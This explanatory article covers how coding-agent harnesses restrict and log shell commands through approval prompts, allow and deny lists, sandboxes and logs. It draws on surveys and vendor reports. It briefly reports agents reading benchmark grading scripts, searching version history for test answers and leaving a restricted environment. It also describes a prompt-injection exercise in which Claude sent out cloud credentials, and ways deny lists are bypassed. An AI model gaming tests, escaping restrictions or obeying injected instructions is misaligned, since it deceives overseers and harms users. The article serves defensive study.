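# Restricting and logging the shell commands of AI agents, including curl and agents that start other agents

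## What happens when an agent runs a shell command

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result until it finishes its task. Agents that write software or operate computer systems act largely through shell commands. A shell command is a line of text that the shell, the program behind a terminal window, interprets to start one or more other programs. These programs normally have the same access as the person or service that started the agent, so a bad command can delete that person's files or send their passwords to a stranger.

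The model cannot run anything by itself. It produces text, and a second program, the harness, checks whether the requested action is allowed and, if so, carries it out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the whole layer of software around a model, including its tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loop. Developers have added controls, from human approval to logs, at various points on the path a command takes from the model to the machine and back.

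### From request to result

A small example of that path comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A person asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as intended.)

The harness first wraps the request in a longer prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the harness adds for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, the current folder, a note on where the agent may write and when it must ask permission, and a list of tools. The shell tool's entry has a name, a one-line description, and fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

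The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields. Here the tool is the shell and the command is `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The command has not run yet. Anthropic's *Bash tool* explains to developers who write their own harness that the model names a command and their application runs it.

Next the harness checks the call against its stored rules. It may run the command, ask a person, or refuse. If it refuses, the loop continues, and the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

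If the harness allows the call, it passes the line to the shell. GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the manual for bash, a common shell, describes the steps that follow. The shell splits the line into words and operators and groups these into simple and compound commands. It then performs expansions, which replace some of the text with other text, for example a pattern with the names of all files that match it. After that it runs the command and waits for an exit status, a number that marks success or failure. Expansions change nothing in a line of two plain words like `npm test`. With a longer line, what the machine runs can differ a good deal from the text the harness checked, so a control that only reads the line must account for what the shell will do with it.

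To run npm, the shell asks the operating system for a new process, which is a running program with its own memory. The shell is the parent and the new process is its child. The child starts as an exact copy of the parent, apart from listed exceptions such as its own process number, according to the *fork(3p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual, which describes the standard behavior of Unix-like systems. It also gets copies of the parent's open files, according to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*. It normally keeps the parent's user identity and environment too. The environment is a set of named values that programs pass to their children, and developers often keep access keys in it.

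npm then reads the project's configuration and starts whatever test program it finds there, and that program may start several more. Each child normally has the same access as its parent. The harness approved two words, but which programs actually run depends on files in the project, and the agent may have edited those files a minute earlier. The operating system checks permissions by user, so without some further control it handles all of these processes exactly as if the developer had typed the command.

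When the tests finish, the harness adds their output to the conversation and queries the model again. In Anthropic's example, the first run shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of the source file and the test file. On its third turn it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. Its fourth reply contains only text, which ends the loop. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, uses the same cycle. GitHub's *Agent loop* calls the harness's part "purely mechanical", since the harness runs the tools and the model determines when to stop.

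Processes can outlast the step that started them. According to Anthropic's tools reference, Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, then usually moves it to the background, where it can keep running after the agent has given its final answer. The research harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) instead kills a command at its time limit and returns whatever the command had printed so far. That harness does not track which files the shell touched, so the model has to run another command to find out.

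### Why the shell is useful and hard to bound

A developer could give the agent a fixed catalog of narrow tools instead of a shell, such as one to read a file, one to send a message and one to create a calendar entry. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by giving two models, Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5, 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. With the shell alone, the models scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher on the software-company tasks than with the catalog alone, and 5 to 7 points higher on the others. They also used 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Offering the catalog alongside the shell brought no detectable gain.

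The larger of those two gaps may be overstated. The software-company benchmark came without a catalog, so the researchers had to build one, and a better catalog might have narrowed the gap. The professional tasks came with their own tools, and there the shell's advantage was smaller but still present for both models. The shell therefore helps with ordinary office work as well as code, and removing it for safety is likely to make the agent perform worse.

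A shell is useful to an agent partly because one text interface gives access to every program on the machine. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for terminal agents, counted more than 720 distinct Linux commands in 11,255 recorded runs, from file listing to database servers and firewall settings. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that every one that lets the model choose its own actions can execute commands. The simplest of them, mini-swe-agent, has a single tool, bash, which it uses for all reading, searching and editing.

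The rest of the advantage comes from composition, which also makes limits hard to set because a harness that checks "a command" is usually checking a small program. A shell line can feed one program's output into another, repeat a step for every file in a folder, or contain a whole script. About 95 percent of the shell calls that Mak and colleagues recorded used some construction of this kind. The median call contained four commands in the software-company tasks, and fewer commands but twelve lines in the professional tasks.

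Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, with access to the user's files, shell and network. Those files include any passwords and cloud keys stored on disk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* justifies this access by arguing that a coding agent would be of limited use without it. Harnesses differ widely in how much they restrict such access. In the versions Rombaut examined, Gemini CLI and OpenCode ran commands directly on the user's system with no isolation, while five other agents ran them inside containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files.

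Two kinds of command will need particular attention. The first is curl, a program that transfers data to or from a network address. Developers use it to download files and query web services, but it can also upload files, so an agent can easily use it to send data out. Agents use curl often. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models on a set of general research tasks, and curl made up about a quarter of the shell commands in three of the four configurations.

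The second kind starts another agent. Claude Code has a built-in tool for this, which launches a subagent with a separate conversation. According to Anthropic, the subagent returns only its final result to the agent that started it. Agent programs are also command-line programs, and several can run without a person at the keyboard, so an ordinary shell command can start one too. The harness can set a subagent's permissions when the built-in tool launches it, whereas the operating system treats an agent started from the shell as another child process.

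### Where harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model, or an outside attacker. A user may deliberately direct the agent to do harm. Perhaps more often, a careless user tells the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command without understanding what it does.

A model can also overstep its task when nobody has asked it to. While Mak and colleagues were setting up their experiment, agents with a shell pulled answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were in a public repository, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers. The researchers blocked the network route to the repository and encrypted the coworker files before the runs they reported. Anthropic has seen its models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test and leave a restricted environment to complete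 a task. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal.

An outside attacker typically uses prompt injection, which is text that reaches the model as data, or as a request that someone has pasted in, and makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The agent loop makes this possible because the harness adds file contents, web pages and command output to the same prompt that holds the user's request, and the model has no certain way to tell which sentences it should obey and which it should only read. An attacker who can edit a project's README, the introductory file that an agent is likely to open first, can therefore try to give the agent orders.

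Current models resist much of this. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. Claude did much worse when the malicious text came through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a colleague's routine request, but its setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it, and in 25 repetitions Claude completed the theft 24 times. Tests of a single prompt can't establish how often such emails would work in general, but they illustrate why the model's own judgment is weak protection when the instruction comes from the person it is supposed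 to obey. The case fits partly into two of Anthropic's categories, a careless user and an outside attacker, and the command that reached the shell would have looked the same in either.

### Preventing, limiting and recording

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have, in the company's view, lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown each time agents have gained new abilities or access.

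Some controls try to stop a harmful command before it runs. Human approval, rules about which commands are acceptable, and reviews by a second model all work this way, and all depend on someone or something recognizing the harm in advance. Other controls limit the damage by restricting what the agent's processes can read, change or contact, which requires no judgment about intent. If the cloud credentials in the February exercise had been outside the agent's environment, the agent could not have sent them anywhere, whoever had written the prompt. The two approaches overlap in practice, because a control that limits the damage from a command does so by blocking some of its individual reads and writes.

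Recording a command preserves evidence of it without interfering with it. Anthropic advises developers to log each command before it runs and its output afterwards, so that there is a record even if the command hangs. People can use the log to investigate, repair damage and improve the rules, but not to recall data that has already left the machine. The log also may not reveal that anything went wrong. Anthropic notes that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data out through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

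Suppose a test file in the earlier example contains code, planted or merely faulty, that deletes files outside the project. A person who has to approve the command sees `npm test` and has little reason to refuse. If the operating system limits where the agent's processes can write, the tests can run but the deletion fails, because the limit also covers child processes. The harness's log will contain `npm test` and the tests' output. To learn which process tried to delete which file, an investigator would also need records from the operating system.

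## 2023 to 2025: a person approves each command

The first widely used control on an agent's actions was to ask the user for approval. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and paused before each action to show it to the user. The user typed a letter to approve one action, or added a number to approve that many in a row. Open Interpreter, released later that year, ran model-written code on the user's computer and waited for the user's approval before each block. Users could turn off the approval step in both programs.

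With an approval prompt, the harness holds the model's tool call, shows the command to a person, and runs it only if the person agrees. The harness doesn't need rules for deciding which commands are dangerous, because the person makes that judgment, knows the project, and will bear the consequences.

Claude Code launched in 2025 with what Anthropic calls the simplest possible defense. The agent could read files freely, but it had to ask before it wrote to a file, ran a shell command or used the network. It could therefore read a password file without asking, and the user could stop the theft of a password only when the agent asked to send data out.

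### What the prompt assumed

An approval protects the user only if they read the command, understand it, and can predict what it will do on that machine.

Anthropic defended the second of these by arguing that the average Claude Code user is a developer, who can read shell commands, knows what a deletion command does, and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Installing those packages seems better evidence that developers tolerate risk than that they judge it well. Anthropic did not assume the same expertise in users of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. A typical office worker can't be expected to judge a shell command that finds files by pattern and deletes them, so the company built fixed limits into that product instead.

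Even an expert can find it hard to predict what a command will do. For example, what `npm test` runs depends on the project's files. A person approving a command usually has to make this prediction in the middle of other work, whereas a reviewer of finished code can see the whole change and come back to it later. The command's effects may also leave no trace in the code.

Command approval also relied on the assumption that nothing would run before the user agreed to it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which broke this assumption. When Claude Code started in a project folder, it read the project's settings, which could name programs to run, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

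### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. The company says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. It concluded that the prompts, which were meant to provide oversight, could arguably reduce it, since some users might stop looking at them.

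Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupted the agent in the middle of its work more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the whole run and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may well suit a skilled user, since a developer who watches a run can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which no single approval prompt would reveal. But an interruption comes after the commands that prompted it, so it can stop a slow mistake, such as a long and misguided rewrite, but is of little use against a single command that deletes a folder or sends out a key. Anthropic adds that drift gets harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands, and even harder when several agents work at once.

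Some users turned off the approval prompts. Claude Code has a setting that skips all approvals, which has "dangerously" in its name and is known to users as YOLO mode. In *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, argued both for and against the setting. In the default mode, the user has to keep watching and approve something every few steps. With approvals off, Willison could leave the agent alone, and he finished three side projects in 48 hours. In one of them, the agent spent 40 minutes getting a newly released model to run on unfamiliar hardware, with only three further instructions from him. The audience cheered when he advised always using the setting, but not when he advised never using it.

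Willison's argument against the setting was prompt injection. When nobody approves the commands, an agent can run an attacker's instructions in the shell unchecked. He recommended still letting the agent work without approval, but in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. His talk is one enthusiast's account, but it explains why the warning in the setting's name does little to deter people, since an agent that needs an answer every few steps ties up the person it was supposed to free.

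### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A year later, two groups of researchers asked developers how they handle these requests.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed people who currently use coding agents, over five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The survey took 20 to 30 minutes and paid six dollars, which attracted many unusable submissions. Of 583 submissions, the researchers first removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed an attention check, or were otherwise unusable, including five from respondents who said they were bots or language models. They then removed 251 that were completed too quickly, all from social media, where the cutoff was 13 minutes. Finally,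 they examined 38 suspicious responses by hand and dropped seven, which left 203 people, 124 from social media and 79 from Prolific.

Such heavy screening can remove honest people who type fast and keep dishonest ones who take their time. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis for each channel separately, and the main estimates had the same direction in both. The sample is still not representative. Nearly two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and about four in five used Claude Code.

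The most common safeguard in the survey, reported by 63 percent, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Sixty-four percent said they often or very often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36 percent) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21 percent). The other five kinds, which included access to personal or customer data, changes to production settings, and destructive or privileged commands, fell in between.

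People who carefully reviewed their agents' code were hardly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Of the other 97 respondents, 67 percent did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 61 percent figure includes both developers who approve only web searches without close review and developers who approve everything that way. The researchers treat approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake, since a familiar, low-risk action may need only a glance. They did not ask which actions respondents had allowed in advance, so two people who gave the same answer may have seen very different prompts. The figures for individual kinds of action are more informative. A fifth of respondents often let an agent read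 secrets without looking closely, and few harmless explanations for this come to mind.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) were less likely to carelessly approve four of the more dangerous kinds of action, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it may equally be that careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs.

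Respondents who knew of the risks, however, tended to review actions less closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and face more prompts. These developers may instead have moved their attention from the prompts to the running agent, as Anthropic's experienced users seem to have done. The result gives little support to the idea that warnings and training alone would make people approve actions more carefully.

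### Who reads the request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people decide whether to give an agent permission. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and based a survey on the recurring answers. Of the 115 other practitioners who took the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Slightly under half of respondents (47.7 percent) said they read permission requests carefully, and about a third said they skim them. Some look for one thing, such as the file name (31.8 percent) or the command or title (25.2 percent), and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the true figures for carelessness are probably higher.

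The interviews show how developers become careless. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. Another found reading and answering each request exhausting. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster way to work, and sometimes switched the prompts off. Deadlines made this worse. One developer with three hours to deliver described reading nothing and shipping the result if it passed a test.

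But people paid more attention to some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1 percent) were more willing to allow read-only access. More than half said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 61.7 percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

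That last answer fits poorly with the other survey, in which people habitually let agents read secrets without close review. The surveys had different samples and asked different questions, which may explain the inconsistency. People may also sincerely believe in a rule but break it when a request interrupts other work and is worded like the forty before it.

Nearly three quarters of the 115 survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One interviewee had approved an action and then seen the agent do something unexpected. The same developer once refused several requests from Codex while using a mode that was supposed to ask first. Eventually the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the developer could not tell whether it complied with the refusals. An approval prompt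 records an answer about a single command, even though the person may have meant it to cover the whole approach.

The same gap makes approvals hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because a person may click "allow" out of habit or tiredness, or to meet a deadline. A harness that learned its rules from those clicks would treat commands approved out of tiredness as commands the person wants to allow.

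### About ten commands for every prompt

Approving commands becomes more tiring as more requests arrive. *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security on Pathfinder* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports one count of these requests from BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for controlling access to computers. Its research group, Phantom Labs, studied activity records from early customers' machines and found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in four weeks, from roughly 132,000 user prompts. BeyondTrust released the count in October 2026 together with a product for controlling agents, so it has an interest in a large number, and its early customers may not be typical.

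Rod Trent points out in *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (2026) that the commands were requests and did not necessarily run successfully. Some may have failed or been refused, so the count is too high as a measure of damage. It is closer to the right measure of the burden on a person who must approve every command, because that person has to answer each request whether or not the command later succeeds.

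The average is 9.7 commands per prompt. A developer who gives an agent 20 prompts in a day would therefore have to approve about 194 commands. That would take 32 minutes at ten seconds each, or 97 minutes at 30 seconds, which is still quick for a script of a dozen lines. The interruptions may be a bigger burden than the reading, because the developer can't leave the desk or concentrate on anything else while the agent works. For the whole sample, ten seconds per command would have added up to about 3,560 hours in four weeks, the full-time work of 22 people.

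In practice, users approve fewer commands, because harnesses run some without asking and users allow others in advance. The number also varies by prompt, since an average of ten commands can include many prompts that lead to one command and a few that lead to hundreds. The long runs are the ones a developer would most like to leave unattended.

### What a 93 percent approval rate can show

An attentive user would approve most prompts if most were harmless, so the 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users aren't looking. Most prompts in ordinary coding work surely are harmless, since much of a developer's day is spent running tests, listing folders and installing well-known packages.

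A little arithmetic shows how weak the overall rate is as evidence. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the chance that the user approves a harmless request, and *a* the chance that the user approves a harmful one. The overall approval rate is then

(1 − *h*) × *s* + *h* × *a*.

Safety depends on *a*, the share of harmful requests that the user approves. But if one request in a thousand is harmful, moving *a* from 0 to 1 raises the overall approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. That rate would be about 93 percent whether the user caught every harmful request or none.

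The refusals, the other 7 percent, don't prove that users were catching danger either. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), and about a third named a risky or destructive command. Many refusals may likewise have come from users who wanted the task done differently, for reasons unrelated to safety.

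One would need the approval rate for harmful requests alone to tell whether people approve requests out of inattention or because the requests are harmless. A company with usage data could have reviewers rate a sample of requests for harm, without seeing what the users decided, and then compare the ratings with the users' decisions. Response times would also help, since nobody reads a twelve-line script in one second. So would the order of requests, because a user who refuses a certain kind of command early in a session and approves the same kind two hours later is probably tired. Wu and colleagues propose a similar test of whether people review less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. The most direct method would be to plant requests known to be harmful in a controlled exercise and count how many people approve them.

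An experiment by Yan, summarized by Salerno and colleagues, comes close to this. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. The participants either approved each action, left the review to a model, or wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. A human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. The rules did worse than either form of action-by-action review, apparently in part because people who could settle a matter in advance mostly chose "ask me", which returned the decision to the same tired person. The participants had nothing real at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The experiment is still better evidence than the 93 percent that human approval fails as a safeguard, because it examines how people respond to actions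 they should refuse.

Both explanations can be true at once, because a high share of harmless requests is likely to make users inattentive over time. If nearly every request is harmless, close reading almost never turns up a problem, and people sensibly read less. By the time a harmful request comes, the user has seen hundreds of harmless ones and expects requests to be fine.

### Keeping approval for what can't be undone

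If the number of questions is what wears people out, they could answer far fewer and spend more time on each. If only one command in a hundred went to a person, the developer with 194 commands a day would get about two questions. Spending five minutes on each would take about 10 minutes a day, compared with the 32 minutes above.

The best candidates for human approval are rare actions that nobody can reverse. A mistaken edit does little harm when the project keeps old versions, because the developer can restore the file. But sent data can't be recalled, and a deleted production database may be lost permanently. Developers seem to want agents to pause before such actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. People also say they are most alert when a request would write or delete something.

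Better approval prompts might also help. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt could state whether the user can undo the action and how. Wu and colleagues propose a preview of the files and resources that an action would touch, but they leave open whether previews improve decisions or only make people more confident in them. It is also untested whether people would pay more attention if prompts were rarer. A fifth of Wu and colleagues' respondents often approved the reading of secrets without close review. They may have formed the habit while approving hundreds of more routine requests, or they may not mind agents reading secrets.

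Deciding which commands a person should review is harder. Deleting a file is trivial if it is temporary and disastrous if it is the only copy of a thesis, and the text of the command doesn't show which it is. If the harness wrongly treats a dangerous command as routine, no human sees it, which is worse than having a tired person review it, who might still notice the danger. Later controls took over some of this sorting. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent, and a reviewing model now approves some of the safer requests. The simplest method, and an early one, was a list of commands that the harness could allow or refuse without asking anyone.

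## 2025: lists of allowed and forbidden commands

A command rule is a stored pattern that determines whether the harness runs a matching command, asks a person about it, or refuses it. Many Claude Code users build up these rules through approval prompts, which often include an option to stop asking. In Anthropic's example, choosing that option for `npm test` saves a rule that lets the tests run without a prompt in that repository. Users can also write rules by hand, and companies can set rules that their employees can't override. Codex got its current rule system in late 2025, judging by the dated changes in its source folder, *codex-execpolicy* (2025).

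The harness enforces these rules with ordinary code. Many projects also keep a file of instructions for the agent, which may forbid some of the same commands. The harness only adds that file to the prompt, so the file can influence what the model requests without changing what the harness allows.

### How a rule matches a command

An exact rule matches only one command. A prefix rule matches every command that starts with certain words, so a rule for `git commit` covers commits with any message. A wildcard rule contains a star that stands for any text. The *Permission Rules* documentation for CodeBuddy, another coding agent, lists the same three forms.

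A small difference in a pattern can change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `ls *` matches the file-listing program `ls` with any options, while `ls*`, without the space, also matches `lsof`, which lists open files. The rule `git * main` is riskier, because the star takes the place of the word that determines what git does. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules of this form.

Several rules may match the same command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so a user who denies everything that starts with `aws` can't then allow one harmless `aws` command. Codex also applies the strictest matching rule. OpenCode instead applies the last matching rule, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven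 harnesses.

A line with several commands has to be split before each command can be checked against the lists. Claude Code splits it at the operators that join commands, such as `&&` (run the next command if this one succeeds). The line runs without a prompt only if every part is acceptable, and one denied part blocks the whole line. Claude Code also strips a fixed set of wrappers, which are programs like `timeout` that run another command, so a rule for the test command still matches when the model adds a time limit.

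Codex matches a command as a list of words instead of a line of text. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each element of a pattern must match the word in the same position. Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection (which sends output to a file or takes input from one) or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single command. A rule that allows one of the commands in it then can't approve the script, but a rule that forbids one doesn't match either, so only the sandbox and the approval settings can restrict it. Claude Code tries to analyze more, looking for denied commands inside loops and nested commands, and it normally asks the user about a line it can't parse.

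The two products also give "allow" different meanings. In Claude Code, an allowed command runs without a prompt. In Codex, it may also run outside the sandbox, with the user's ordinary access, so a careless allow rule removes the sandbox's protection as well as the prompt.

### Five commands under four rules

Suppose a developer gives Claude Code four rules, adapted from a sample in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*:

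- allow `npm run *`
- allow `git commit *`
- ask `npm run deploy *`
- deny `git push *`

In the manual mode, which asks by default, five ordinary commands would have these results:

| Command | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run build` | Runs | It matches the allow rule for `npm run`. |
| `npm run deploy` | Asks | It matches an allow rule and an ask rule, and Claude Code checks ask rules first. |
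| `git commit -m "Fix typo" && git push` | Refused | Claude Code splits the line at `&&`, and the second part matches the deny rule. The commit doesn't run either. |
| `git status` | Runs | No rule matches, but Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that includes this one. |
| `npm install` | Asks | No rule matches, and the command isn't in the read-only set. |

Codex could run the last command inside its sandbox without any matching rule, since its rules only concern what runs outside.

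Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, wrote a check of this kind as a formula. Sema Code is a coding agent that developers can embed in other programs. Its permission function *P* gives each command one of three results: allow, deny, or request, which means a prompt to the user. Let *W* be the list of allowed commands, and let a line *c* consist of the commands *c*₁ to *c*ₚ, joined by shell operators. The head of a command is the word or words it starts with. Then

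*P*(*c*) = allow if and only if head(*c*ᵢ) ∈ *W* for every *i* from 1 to *p*.

If any head is missing from *W*, Sema Code prepares to ask the user for permission. In a second stage, before the user sees the prompt, a model breaks the line into parts and compares them with known patterns of command injection, in which one command is hidden inside another. If the model finds a risk, Sema Code adds a severe warning to the prompt or denies the command. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model will miss some attacks and that each analysis requires an extra model call.

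The formula depends only on the heads, so a line whose heads are all in *W* passes the first stage regardless of its other words. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, the model analyzes only lines that fail that stage.

### What a command's text leaves out

The harness reads a command before the shell expands it, so it can't reliably determine what a variable will hold or which files a wildcard will match. Claude Code asks for approval before running some otherwise read-only commands that contain a wildcard, because the wildcard could match a file whose name the command would interpret as an option to delete files.

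One response is to undo common disguises before matching. *CARE* (2026), a proposed checker for agents' shell commands, first rewrites each command into a standard form. It then scores the result from 0 to 1 on four aspects, namely what the command does (*m*), which paths it touches (*h*), whether it fits a known dangerous pattern (*k*) and how suspicious its structure was (*s*). The total is

0.3*m* + 0.3*h* + 0.3*k* + 0.1*s*,

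and the checker blocks the command if the total reaches 0.35. No single aspect can contribute more than 0.3, so at least two must raise concern. A disguised command to delete system logs scored 0.975 in one example. In another, a routine copy of files to a second machine got only a warning from the fixed rules, and a model then allowed it.

Repairs to Claude Code show how much a text check has to cover. Some concerned redirection, where a rule about a program did not cover the file that the program would read from or write to. Claude Code now checks those files against its file rules. Another repair concerned links to folders. A deny rule written with the link's name used to miss the folder's real path, and newer versions apply it to both. Claude Code also now asks for approval before it runs a program that normally only lists running processes in a way that prints their environment variables,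 which may include access keys.

A built-in list that Anthropic maintains also had a gap. One mode of Claude Code uses this list to identify programs that can run arbitrary code, and sends them to a reviewing model even if the user has allowed them. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can also start a shell. They reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they wrote the paper.

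Even a harness that parsed shell text perfectly would still face the problem posed by `npm test` and many other developer tools. Formal, a software company whose developers use Claude Code, examined the tools those developers would most like to allow: the test runner, the code generator, the build tool, the style checker and the program that manages containers. Each could be made to run almost any command, usually through project files that the agent can edit. Formal concluded that allowing a few such tools together with file edits "often allows running any code".

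Lethean's *Core Agent*, a public software project, has Codex rules that allow the Go programming language's build and test commands outside the sandbox as "safe read/build operations". Developers normally use the commands that way, but `go test`, like `npm test`, runs whatever code the project's test files contain.

Formal's argument is about what an agent could do, however unlikely, and it assumes that the agent can edit files without approval. Reading every edit before allowing the tests to run is a good defense, but it brings back most of the prompts. Harness developers can also handle the riskiest tools separately. In Claude Code, for example, a prefix rule for `find`, which searches for files, doesn't cover the options that make it delete files or start other programs.

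The text of a command may also fail to show what the command will act on. Formal's developers saw Claude Code try to run `psql`, which sends queries to a database. That would be alarming on a database of customer records, but Formal also has a disposable test database, where such queries are routine. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a sample rule with a similar problem, but does not remark on it. The rule lets Codex use three read-only commands to inspect Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. It matches the start of the command, but a later option or a settings file may determine whether the command acts on a test or live system.

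### Restricted shells and sudo

Unix administrators faced most of these problems decades before AI agents. A restricted shell is an ordinary shell with some abilities removed. In bash's version, the user can't change folders, alter the list of places where the shell looks for programs, start a program by its full path, or redirect output to a file. These limits apply only to that shell, so if the administrator leaves the user a text editor that can open another shell, the new shell doesn't have them. The bash manual now refers readers who need a restricted environment to containers and similar operating system features.

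The program sudo lets chosen users run chosen commands with an administrator's rights. Its manual warns that allowing everything except a few named commands generally doesn't work, since users can reach the same program in other ways. It also warns about permitted programs that can start a shell, and about wildcards in a command's arguments, which can match more words than the administrator intended. A setting prevents a permitted program from starting others, but it doesn't work for every program.

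Sudo has remained in use despite all this, partly because it usually grants extra privileges to an account that lacks them. If a command isn't on the list, the user can still run it without sudo, and the operating system refuses whatever the account has no right to do. By contrast, an agent's processes usually start with the developer's full access, and the command rules are meant to remove some of it by checking the text of commands. If the rules miss a command, it runs with that full access unless a sandbox restricts it.

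### Deny lists against allow lists

A deny list fails when its author forgets a command that should be blocked. Chen and Lin measured how often this happens, using 1,709 Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode deny lists from public GitHub projects. They looked at seven kinds of file operation, such as reading, deleting and changing permissions. A model proposed commands that might achieve the same result as a blocked one, and the researchers ran each in a sandbox to check.

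Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists that blocked one way of performing an operation left at least one other way open, depending on the operation. List authors would have to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely, but only three to block changes to file permissions. The true gaps are probably larger, since the model can't have listed every alternative and the study left out network operations.

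Chen and Lin also tested why list writers miss commands. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that the writers don't know them. The median command with several uses got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands with one use, perhaps because developers need the versatile ones for other work. Few of the missing commands had a hidden function. Among commands whose short help page mentions the operation in question, 40.1 percent were working alternatives, compared with 5.7 percent of the rest.

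These figures are based on the assumption that an author who blocks one way of deleting a file wants to block them all. Some surely do, especially those trying to protect passwords. Others may have listed `rm`, the usual deletion command, because the agent kept using it carelessly, and for them the list may work well enough. The study shows that a deny list won't stop an attacker who controls the agent's commands, but not how often an ordinary agent gets past one.

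The effect of an omission also depends on how the tool handles commands that no rule mentions. Claude Code's manual mode still prompts the user for most of them, while OpenCode by default allows most commands within the project folder. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, used Claude Code with settings that allowed every shell command except a few programs denied by name, including curl. With such settings, a command missing from the deny list runs without anyone seeing it first, though the researchers also turned on the sandbox.

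An allow list fails more safely, because a forgotten command only triggers a prompt. But prompts become frequent when agents join several commands in a line. Suppose an allow list covers 90 percent of the commands an agent uses, and the commands in a line are independent of each other. A line of four commands, the median in the software-company tasks of Mak and colleagues, would then pass without a prompt 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66 percent, so the user would have to answer a prompt for about one line in three.

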